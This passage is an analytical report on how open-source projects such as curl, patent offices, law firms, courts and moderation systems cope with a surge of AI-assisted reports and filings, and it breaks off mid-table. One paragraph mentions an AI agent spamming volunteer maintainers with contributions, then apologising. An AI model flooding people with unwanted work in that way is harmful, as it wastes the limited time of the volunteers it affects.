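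Anthropic is making the change in one step, about six weeks after announcing it. Project Zero will take until January 2028 to reach 30 days, partly because the vendors it consulted feared that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Some vendors also warned that a very short deadline would make them fix Project Zero's findings before worse flaws that other people had reported. Others might decide that they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Both fears are reasonable, and the example of flaws A and B in the previous section shows how a publication date can reverse the best order of repair.

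The two organisations also treat severity differently. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Minor flaws probably do leak as fast as serious ones for that reason, but a leak of a serious flaw does more damage, and a team that cannot fix everything in a month needs to know what to fix first. Anthropic's two deadlines give maintainers a roughly correct order, provided the severity ratings are sound.

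Both policies allow exceptions. Anthropic will agree a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and says it will make more in rare cases. For a flaw that attackers are already using, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days, as before.

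Anthropic admits that shorter periods may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include guidance with each report, and a patch where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also offers some maintainers free use of its models, which may help them write patches but will help less with curl's release schedule or with users who are slow to update.

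The new deadlines may cover only a minority of Anthropic's reports, because they exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic has sent most of its reports without outside review. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic has not said what deadline the unreviewed findings will have. Excluding them spares maintainers from checking thousands of uncertain reports within a month, but an attacker may find a flaw just as easily when nobody has reviewed Anthropic's report of it.

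## Limiting what reaches the people who check

Sending an unreviewed report takes very little effort, but the maintainer who receives it has to spend time checking it. Stenberg quotes figures from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in engineers' time, or about $36 per finding.

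A company that scans its own program pays for both the scan and the reviews, so it has a reason to stop when the reviews cost more than the flaws are worth. An outsider who scans an open-source program pays only the 9 cents for the scan, so they don't have that reason to stop.

### Why senders send too much

Suppose a project pays $500 for each real flaw, and fixing one is worth $5,000 to it. A report costs the sender $1 to produce and the project $200 to check. If a report has a 1% chance of being real, the average results are

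sender: 1% × $500 − $1 = a gain of $4

project: 1% × ($5,000 − $500) − $200 = a loss of $155.

The sender gains by sending the report, although the sender and the project together lose $151. Someone who paid for both the report and the check would send it only if its chance of being real was above 201/5,000, or about 4%. The sender, who pays only for the report, profits whenever that chance is above 1/500, or 0.2%. The project would be better off not receiving reports whose chance of being real falls between those two figures.

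If the project stops paying and the sender values public credit for a flaw at $50, the sender's threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%. Ending the reward removes many bad reports, but those between 2% and 4% still arrive. It may also remove some good ones, because a skilled researcher who needs two weeks to find a subtle flaw may not be able to afford to work unpaid.

### How curl changed its rules

In September 2025, curl received three or four reports a week, already about twice its long-run average. Stenberg counted almost 600 reports in a little over six years, or fewer than two a week. The project had been paying for valid reports since April 2019, according to his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

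Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Within a month the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026). The end of rewards may not fully explain the drop, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for receiving vulnerability reports, to GitHub, and Stenberg wondered whether some senders hadn't found the new address. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, partly because it couldn't publish invalid reports or label the made-up ones on GitHub.

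Made-up reports have practically disappeared since that spring, but accurate ones have taken their place. Stenberg (2026) writes in his weekly email, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, that curl received about 10 reports a day over a weekend in mid-October and the days after it. That is about twenty times the rate of September 2025, and curl was offering no money for them. AI had played some part in every report of the previous few months.

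The payoff example explains the made-up reports better than it explains these. About 11% of the findings that Anthropic's scanner sent curl in November were vulnerabilities, well above the 4% threshold, but all of them were minor, so fixing one was probably worth far less than $5,000. When a team has no spare hours, checking one report also means leaving another unread. The sender cannot see this happen and may honestly believe that the report is a favour.

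Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the advice he often gets to ignore "AI slop", because the reports are typically correct, though much too wordy, and leaving a real vulnerability open because AI found it would betray curl's users. The project has no legal duty to fix anything, but it has a reputation to protect, and a few of its maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases. It also can't dismiss only the minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE programme has an appeals process, and if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, somebody else will.

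Curl chose to handle most reports in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should post flaws of low or medium severity in the project's public issue tracker and use HackerOne only for worse ones. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so nearly all the work became public. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains that anyone can comment on whether a bug is dangerous, and that the team will reconsider a rating if someone argues convincingly against it.

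Stenberg also hopes for better fixes. Whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, many researchers now use AI models to check the fixes for mistakes and omissions. If they can see the fixes being discussed, they may find those problems before the release.

Attackers can read the same discussions. Curl already put its fixes for minor flaws in the public code early, but without mentioning security. Now attackers can see a problem before it is fixed, and its security label suggests that it may be useful to them. The team accepts this because the flaws are minor and reporters almost never describe a serious flaw as a small one. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) wants other projects to adopt something similar. That seems sensible for a project as closely watched as curl, but a little-known library might attract attackers without attracting people who would help fix the flaws.

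Stenberg wrote in an email on 14 November that the tracker had received more than 50 reports, though this may include the 45 from Anthropic. The following week brought only eight new ones, none of them a vulnerability. Comparing that with October's 10 a day may exaggerate the fall, because the October figure came from an exceptionally bad stretch. Stenberg also noted in his 21 November email that more people were sending bugs found with AI without calling them security problems, so part of the fall may reflect a change in how reports were classified. In an email on 5 December, he wrote that curl was still getting a lot of reports and had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, compared with 13 confirmed by 24 October.

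By late November 2026, curl had accepted code from over 200 people that year, more than in any previous year. Five of the 14 most active contributors were newcomers. Stenberg thinks that AI gave many of them the confidence to start, and that the public reports gave them something to work on. He now spends more time reviewing their code, so part of the workload has shifted again.

### Evidence, caps and fees

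A project can refuse any report that lacks a proof of concept. Producing one used to be difficult, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two", so the requirement no longer keeps the number of reports down. It still screens out reports of imaginary crashes, but not reports of real bugs that endanger nobody, which are now most of what curl's team has to sort through. The requirement would also exclude a report from a user who sees a program accept a wrong password once a month and can't work out how to reproduce it.

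curl's disclosure policy lists examples of problems that the team does not consider vulnerabilities. A careful sender can give this list to an AI model and drop matching findings before anyone else reads them. The policy also asks senders to explain the problem briefly in their own voice. This is a reasonable test of whether they understand it, although a model can imitate a brief human explanation, and the rule is hard on people who use AI because they struggle to write in English.

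Caps limit how much any one person can send. In October, curl cut the number of code changes a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not AI helped write them. A limit on open changes adjusts to the maintainers' speed. One person can submit 14 changes a week if the maintainers finish each within a day, but only two a month if each takes a month. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv set a fixed limit of two papers a month for each submitter in 2026.

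Neither kind of cap helps when a thousand people send one item each. A sender with several accounts can also get around a cap unless the receiver verifies identities. Caps also unfairly hold back the most productive good contributors, so a project may want to raise the limit for anyone whose earlier work was sound.

A deposit that the sender loses if a report is false would address the incentive directly. In the payoff example, a deposit of $20 raises the sender's threshold from 0.2% to

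(1 + 20) / (500 + 20) = 4%,

which is about where it should be. But someone would have to decide what counts as false. If the sender loses the deposit whenever a bug is not a vulnerability, people will stop reporting useful bugs. If the sender gets it back for any real bug, the deposit won't deter most of what curl now receives. It would also exclude a student for whom $20 is a lot of money, while a company advertising its scanner would hardly notice.

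Patent offices have long charged fees. The European Patent Office, for example, charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. Naito reports that after it introduced a new charge for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where an office charges for claims but hardly at all for length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades. Applicants respond to what an office charges for, and may shift the examiners' work to another part of the document.

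Receivers can also screen reports by the sender's past behaviour. Stenberg wants a reporting system that can ban abusive users, limit how often people send reports and require accounts to be a certain age. He suspects that projects will eventually have to share information about reporters' records. This would screen out people who repeatedly waste maintainers' time, at least until they open new accounts. But newcomers have no record, and curl would have lost some of its best help in 2026 if it had kept them out. Some senders are also AI agents. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes one that posted an apology to a project and promised to read project policies before contributing. Whoever set up such an agent may care little about a bad reputation.

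Curl publishes every report once the team has dealt with it, including the wrong ones. This may lead people who use their own names to check more carefully before they send anything. Anonymous senders have little to lose, though, and a cautious beginner may stay silent about a real flaw for fear of looking foolish. Senders can also search the published reports to see whether somebody has already found the same bug.

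Projects can also pay people to check. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort and fix the flaws reported to them, according to the Atlantic Council. The money came from seven AI and software companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so some of the firms whose models produce the reports are helping to pay for the checks. At Contrast Security's rate of about $72 an hour, the grants would buy roughly 22,000 checks of one working day each if none of the money went on repairs, compared with the over 31,000 unreviewed candidates that Anthropic alone had in November.

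Paid staff don't have to turn anyone away, but they need to know the code, and a large organisation can employ people who do. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation's own security team analysed AI scans of two of its projects. A donation from Anthropic later helped to extend this work. Small projects without a foundation behind them are the most likely to lack such staff.

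### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October 2026, lets open-source maintainers choose whether to receive reports. Maintainers of important projects can apply, and Anthropic then periodically scans their code for free. It sends them whatever the model finds, without human review.

Anthropic launched the service because it did not have enough people to review its findings. Projects that can check the findings about their own code do not have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, and their maintainers know the code better than an outside reviewer does. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed.

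In terms of the payoff example, the party that has to check the reports now decides whether they arrive, but it must decide before it knows how many will come or how good they will be. Refusing may not keep the reports away. Stenberg writes that if curl had not asked for the scan, somebody else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same problems.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that Anthropic has solved its own problem by leaving the sorting to maintainers, and that whether this also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. The objection correctly describes who does the work, but it is less convincing as a complaint because joining is voluntary, and a maintainer with time may well prefer an unreviewed report today to a reviewed one next year.

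Curl joined because Anthropic had recently reported the serious flaw that led to the early October release. The first delivery was a single email with 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic promises to send its ordinary reports at a pace maintainers can handle. Here Stenberg had to set the pace himself, so he posted the 45 reports to the public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. The team accepted only five of them as vulnerabilities.

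Stenberg wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, curl might reconsider taking part. In early December Anthropic's scanner sent 25 more, all rated low, and the team put them aside until after curl's release on 9 December. Letting each project choose a minimum severity would spare it much of this work. But a project that accepted only findings rated medium or above would have received just one of the first 45 findings and missed four real, though minor, vulnerabilities.

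### Rationing reviewers' time

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow*, published in August 2026, proposes rules for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit and no machine can establish whether a submission is right. Such institutions already face surges. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

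Naito measures the load as the number of submissions times the hours each one takes to review. If the load exceeds the hours available, reviewers have to leave submissions unread or read them less carefully. Some evidence of less careful reading comes from American patent examiners. When promotion leaves them with fewer hours for each application, they search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

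Suppose an institution has twice the reviewing hours it needs today, and the load grows by 30% a year. It will run out of hours after

ln(2) / ln(1.3) = 2.6 years.

The next table applies the same formula to different remedies.

| What the institution does now | Years until it runs out of hours |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 |
| Doubles its reviewers | 5.3 |
| Makes every review 95% quicker, permanently | 14.1 |
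| Cuts the growth of the load to 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Cuts the growth of the load to 5% a year | 14.2 |
| Stops the growth | Never |

Making every review twenty times as fast delays the problem about as long as slowing the load's growth to 5% a year. Naito concludes that institutions should limit growth, because hiring and better tools only postpone the point at which reviewers run out of hours. This conclusion depends on reviewing getting faster once and then not improving further. If AI tools made reviewers 30% faster every year, the load would never exceed their capacity.

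Under Naito's proposal, a computer first scores each submission by counting things such as claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the typical count in that field, treats anything below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. Suppose a typical patent application has 15 claims, 40 pages and 20 references. One with 30 claims, 80 pages and 10 references scores

2 × 2 × 1 = 4,

if all three counts have equal weight. Without the minimum of 1, the short list of references would have halved the score. Multiplying makes sense where an examiner has to compare every claim with every reference. The typical counts should come from a fixed period, preferably before AI became common, so that longer applications don't gradually become normal.

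Each person has an allowance of low-scoring submissions that go straight into the queue. For each submission beyond that, someone with a verified identity has to wait before it can enter, and a higher score means a longer wait. Naito uses waiting time instead of a fee because a fee large enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other people. A company could still hire people to wait, but it would need more of them for every extra submission.

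The institution also fixes the total hours that its reviewers work, say 100 a week, and carries over whatever they don't finish. This protects the reviewers and the care they can take, but applicants can still face delays. If each week's submissions need 150 hours of review, the backlog grows by 50 hours a week. The institution then has to accept longer waits, set quotas or hold a lottery. Naito argues that people can see and challenge a published rule or a long queue more easily than a gradual loss of care.

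Nobody has shown that such a score predicts reviewing time. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, the scheme lasts a median of three years longer than better supervision alone. In most of them, that advantage disappears if the scheme's effect on the load wears off within about six years, as it might if AI models learn to write submissions that score well. Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time, which seems right.

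Charging for length, regardless of content, would work badly for reports of software flaws. A two-line report can take days to assess, so length is a poor guide to the work a report will cause. A flaw also gets more dangerous while its report waits, whereas a patent applicant keeps the original filing date however long the queue is. A scheme that ignores content can't let the urgent reports through first. Charging for length might still persuade people to send curl shorter reports.

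### Why a cap on each person may not hold

The total number of submissions can grow even when nobody exceeds a personal limit. Suppose a conference usually receives 800 papers, and AI makes papers much easier to write. The organisers limit each author to five submissions, publish every paper under its authors' names, and ask for a video of an author explaining the work.

If every paper had three authors, 960 people could submit 1,600 papers without exceeding the limit. With the same reviewers working the same hours, each paper would get half as much review time as before.

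Naito's case for limiting how many papers each person can submit has a weakness, because such limits stop growth in submissions only if the number of people submitting stays the same. AI makes that less likely because it lets people write papers in fields where they previously couldn't.

The videos would address a different problem, which is that some authors can't explain their own proofs. They will probably find it hard to record a convincing explanation, and a reviewer may notice this sooner than an error on page 40. But if each video lasted ten minutes, one person would need about 270 hours to watch all 1,600. Some good mathematicians also explain their work badly, especially in a second language, and publishing the names may lead reviewers to trust famous authors more than unknown ones.

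The organisers could keep the total near 800 only by capping it directly and turning away half of the papers. A lottery would take no reviewing time, but it would be as likely to reject a careful paper as a careless one.

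## Checking AI work in courts and law firms

US federal courts generally can't refuse cases because they are too busy, whereas a conference with too few reviewers can turn papers away. Only Congress can create more judgeships. The courts expect lawyers and litigants to check their own work before it reaches a judge. How much work that takes depends on the task. Anyone can usually find out in a minute or two whether a court case exists, but finding everything relevant to a large lawsuit can mean searching a million documents.

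### Searching documents for a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including ones that damage the side handing them over. A large company may have to search millions of emails, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review. Reviewers read some documents and mark each one as relevant or irrelevant. Software learns from their decisions and ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant. In a version called continuous active learning, the reviewers read the top of the list, the software revises its ranking, and they repeat this until they find hardly any more relevant documents. The remaining documents go into a discard pile unread. Lawyers can also write instructions on what counts as relevant and have a language model label every document.

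Lawyers need to know how many relevant documents the software missed. An expert can mark each document in a random sample of the whole collection as relevant or not, and the recall is the share of the relevant documents in the sample that the software had found. If relevant documents are rare, though, a sample of 1,000 may contain only a handful. Lawyers can also sample the documents the software discarded, which is called an elusion test.

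Suppose the discard pile holds 900,000 documents. A reviewer reads 1,500 of them, chosen at random, and finds 6 relevant ones. The estimated number of relevant documents in the pile is

900,000 × 6 / 1,500 = 3,600.

The margin of error is wide because the estimate rests on only six documents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,300 to 7,800.

Whether 3,600 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers found. If they found 12,000, recall is 12,000/15,600, or 77%, with a plausible range of 61% to 90%. If they found only 1,200, recall is 25%. In both cases the lawyers could truthfully tell a judge that 99.6% of the discarded documents they sampled were irrelevant, so a judge should also ask for the recall.

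Reading 6,000 discarded documents instead of 1,500 would roughly halve the margin of error, but it would not correct the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer overlooks a third of the relevant documents, the sample of 1,500 contains nine relevant documents rather than the six found, and the estimate for all the discarded documents should be 5,400. The test also counts every document equally, although one missed email may decide the case.

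### Language models and human reviewers

In June 2026, Keeling and colleagues published a comparison for Redgrave LLP, using 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. A language-model tool called aiR had a recall of 88% and a precision of 29%. The older process, in which contract lawyers read documents in the order suggested by ranking software, had a recall of 64% and a precision of 39%. Both recall figures are based on the 73 relevant documents that an expert found in a random sample of 1,000.

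Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that the comparison was unfair. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the contract lawyers also coded it as relevant, while aiR's labels were final. Recall looks very different when both tools follow the same rule:

| Tool | Recall if contract lawyers have the final say | Recall if the software has the final say |
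|---|---|---|
| Language model (aiR) | 59.5% | 88% |
| Ranking software | 64% | 97% |

The 97% is less impressive because the ranking software had put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents by then. Handing all of those over would make the relevant ones hard to find and reveal a lot of private material.

Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, which learned from the contract lawyers' decisions on 2,000 documents. It roughly matched the language model and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware once the documents were in a suitable format. They have an interest in that result, and it comes from a single lawsuit. But the language model may have had an advantage, because so much has been written about the opioid cases.

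The contract lawyers and the expert disagreed a great deal about which documents were relevant. The lawyers rejected about a third of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers considered relevant. A recall of 88% therefore means the model found 88% of the documents one expert would have chosen.

aiR's low precision could also fall further in a larger collection. The figures imply that it labelled about 17% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. If it did the same in a collection where only 1% of documents were relevant, its precision would fall from 29% to about 5%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a larger collection may contain more documents that are easy to reject. Cormack and Grossman point to tests from 2009 in which older methods reached 67% to 88% precision even though at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant.

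Language models may have a clearer advantage in routine work. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared models with lawyers and billing staff at reviewing legal invoices line by line. The best models scored 81% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best group of people scored 43%. Human review cost an average of $4.27 per invoice, compared with a few cents at most for the models. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software to legal departments, so a test by one of its customers would be more convincing.

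US judges have allowed technology-assisted review since 2012, when a magistrate judge in New York approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. They expect a reasonable search at a cost proportionate to the case, not a perfect one. Cormack and Grossman write that the legal industry widely accepts review by contract lawyers, who missed about a third of the expert's documents here. A party whose language model does as well as those lawyers on a random sample would have a good argument that its search was reasonable too. Its opponent might still ask to see the model's instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential.

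### Invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools.

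Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database listed only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin must have added over 200 of those 944 cases after that. Adding 86 more cases to the third quarter would bring it level with the first.

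The legal-data company Vaquill analysed the database's 1,492 American cases in October. People without lawyers accounted for 59% and lawyers for 39%. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About one in five of the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction. About one in four led to a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, in Oregon. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

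The database cannot show how common invented citations are, because it includes only the ones that judges noticed and wrote about. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises a study of millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. The researchers found that about 6% of citations were defective in every year, with no spike after AI became popular. Most of those defects were presumably slips, such as a wrong page number, and a few thousand invented cases would be hard to see among them. Invented cases can still do harm, because a reader can often find the right case despite a typing error but can't find one that doesn't exist.

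### Why people file them anyway

Looking up a case is quick. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this from the non-profit Free Law Project. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes a minute to look up, checking them all takes half an hour. A volunteer software maintainer may need days to assess a single flaw report, so lack of time is a much better excuse in software security than in law.

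The incentives to check are weaker than the headlines suggest. At $300 an hour, skipping a half-hour check saves $150. A lawyer who cared only about money and expected a $3,000 penalty would do the check only if the chance of being penalised was above 150/3,000, or 5%. Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their licence, so habit probably explains much of the failure to check. After years of using databases that contain only real cases, a lawyer may not think to check that a case exists.

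Some lawyers fail to check even after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with AI and not checking the citations. The lawyer also filed a correction, which no longer presented the invented passages as quotations but still misdescribed the cases.

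People without lawyers have a better excuse than lawyers for citing invented cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that they often don't know that AI can invent cases and have no subscription to the commercial databases. A case missing from a free database may still be real. Checking whether a real case supports the argument also takes more than a minute, because somebody has to read it.

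Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of the models behind ChatGPT to write the same 92 legal documents. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with the earliest models to 1.2% with one from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more lesser-known ones, which take longer to verify. All of these models are now at least a year old, so Charlotin may still be right that the latest tools have improved.

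AI can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and let GPT-5 search legal databases for them. The next table combines their results with two figures from Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97% |
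| The brief misdescribes the case | 84% |
| The brief alters a quotation | 83% |
| The page number is wrong | 18% |

The checker's overall scores imply that about half of its alarms were correct, even though about a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. In an ordinary brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would be false. A court could sensibly run such a tool on every filing to look for cases that don't exist, but someone would have to read the cases before accusing a lawyer of misdescribing them.

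### What a signature promises

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every document filed in a federal civil case, and people without lawyers to sign their own. Anyone who presents such a document to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. The judge in *Mata* wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The duty is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

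An opponent who wants a penalty under Rule 11 must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. If the signer does neither, the judge can order the signer to pay the opponent's legal fees. Judges can also act on their own initiative without waiting 21 days, but a fine under the rule then goes to the court. Either way, the penalty should be no larger than needed to deter people from doing the same thing.

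The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers on how their professional duties apply to generative AI (GAI). According to Vaquill, the opinion says that the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", and that managers must set clear policies. A lawyer might reasonably skim an AI summary that only a colleague will read, but should check every citation in a brief.

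Lawyers who buy a specialist AI tool still have a duty to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research systems that look up real sources still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. In April 2026 a federal appeals court told a lawyer who had used a well-known legal publisher's AI that this duty applied.

UNC Law Library reports that Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require people to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Elsewhere, the rules vary from court to court. Denning found in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that only one trial court district in North Carolina had an order on AI. A federal appeals court covering Texas considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it.

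Florida's approach seems better than asking who used AI. The researchers who examined millions of filings argue that courts should treat a false citation the same way whether a person or an AI produced it. A specific rule adds little to a lawyer's duties under Rule 11, but it may help someone filing for the first time, because they are unlikely to know what a reasonable inquiry involves. Nobody has good evidence that rules or penalties have changed lawyers' habits. Garner, who writes on legal language for the *ABA Journal*, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

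### More people suing without a lawyer

Even a filing with no invented cases can take up a judge's time. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted non-prisoner federal civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer. There were about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022 and 41,490 in 2025, and their share of all cases rose from 11% to 16.8%. Nearly all of the increase was in cases where the plaintiff had no lawyer. It was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and other cases that depend largely on setting out the facts clearly, and was almost absent from specialised fields such as patents.

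Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time and there was no comparison group. They ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and found AI-written text in 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Detector-based estimates of the percentage of complaints written with AI are unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* adds that detectors disproportionately flag writing by people whose first language isn't English. The number of cases is stronger evidence of the load on courts because it doesn't depend on a detector.

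Each case also produces more paperwork. By mid-2025, a case involving someone without a lawyer generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other events in the court's record) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. With more cases and more entries in each, the total per court rose 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides produced about 23% more entries each, so lawyers may be using AI to write more too.

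Even so, about the same share of cases ended within 180 days as before. Perhaps the courts had spare capacity, or many of the new entries needed little attention. Judges and their clerks may also be giving each document less time, as patent examiners do when they have fewer hours per application. Shah and Levy's data can't show which of these explanations hold, and include too few recent cases to show whether delays have begun since.

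*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many others find cases that people prepare with AI's help easier to rule on, though there are more of them. When people file without a lawyer, judges have to read the filing generously and try to work out what it means, so a clear complaint can save them time. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges or special sorting procedures, and relaxing limits on judges' own use of AI.

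*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares complaints written by people without lawyers, some with signs of AI drafting and some without. Those with signs of AI drafting cited more law and came more often from people who appeared to be suing for the first time. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant answered. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may make complaints easier to draft without improving access to justice.

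Cohen-Sasson's result is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes had hardly changed overall, because only about 17% of the complaints whose outcomes Cohen-Sasson compared showed signs of AI. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in that group would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points. Cohen-Sasson's comparison doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case, since people whose cases are too weak to attract a lawyer may be more likely to use AI.

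The extra cases have helped some people. Among cases that ended within 180 days, settlements involving someone without a lawyer rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or about two extra settlements for every five extra dismissals. The figures don't show how much the settlements were worth, or how many of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer. But a court that discouraged all AI-assisted filings would probably prevent many of the settlements as well as the dismissals.

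The $405 filing fee already discourages some weak cases. It has not prevented the increase, and a higher fee would also keep out people with good cases and little money.

### What law has that software security lacks

A named person signs each court filing, and a lawyer who signs carelessly can lose the right to practise. By contrast, someone who sends a false report to the curl software project can use an invented name and lose nothing when the team rejects it.

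The opposing party in a lawsuit also has a reason to look for mistakes. In the Delaware dispute, the defendants found the invented quotations and then the false statements that remained in the correction. Their lawyers did this as part of defending their clients, while many maintainers check flaw reports as volunteers in their spare time. Maintainers are the only people with a similar interest in disproving a flaw report, and they already have too many to read.

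A judge can make a lawyer who files faulty AI work pay for the checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge removed a lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the opponent's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. An open-source project that spends a week on a worthless report has no practical way to charge anyone for that time.

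These protections work less well when the author has no money or the opponent has no lawyer. They are also weaker in document review, because the opponent can't see the discarded documents and has to rely on the other side's sample of them.

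## Reviewing what AI flags in content moderation

Content moderation often has no equivalent of the opposing side in a lawsuit, which has a reason to look for mistakes. When software wrongly removes a post, often only its author objects, and when it misses a harmful one, the victim may not know the post exists. The platform largely decides how many mistakes of each kind to accept when it sets the confidence score at which its software acts.

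Platforms usually start by comparing a new upload with files that people have already judged prohibited. If nothing matches, a classifier (a model trained on earlier decisions) scores how likely the post is to break a rule. Software removes posts with very high scores, human reviewers look at those with middling scores, and the rest stay up unless somebody complains. Users can usually appeal if their post is removed.

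### What moving a threshold does

Suppose people publish a million posts in a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a classifier scores each post from 0 to 100.

| Score | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 4,000 | 200 |
| 80 to 94 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 to 79 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Below 50 | 1,000 | 969,800 |

Suppose also that a reviewer can check 500 posts a day and is always right, which real reviewers are not. The platform could then choose among these policies:

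| Software removes | People review | Harmless posts removed | Harmful posts left up | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | Nothing | 200 | 6,000 | 0 |
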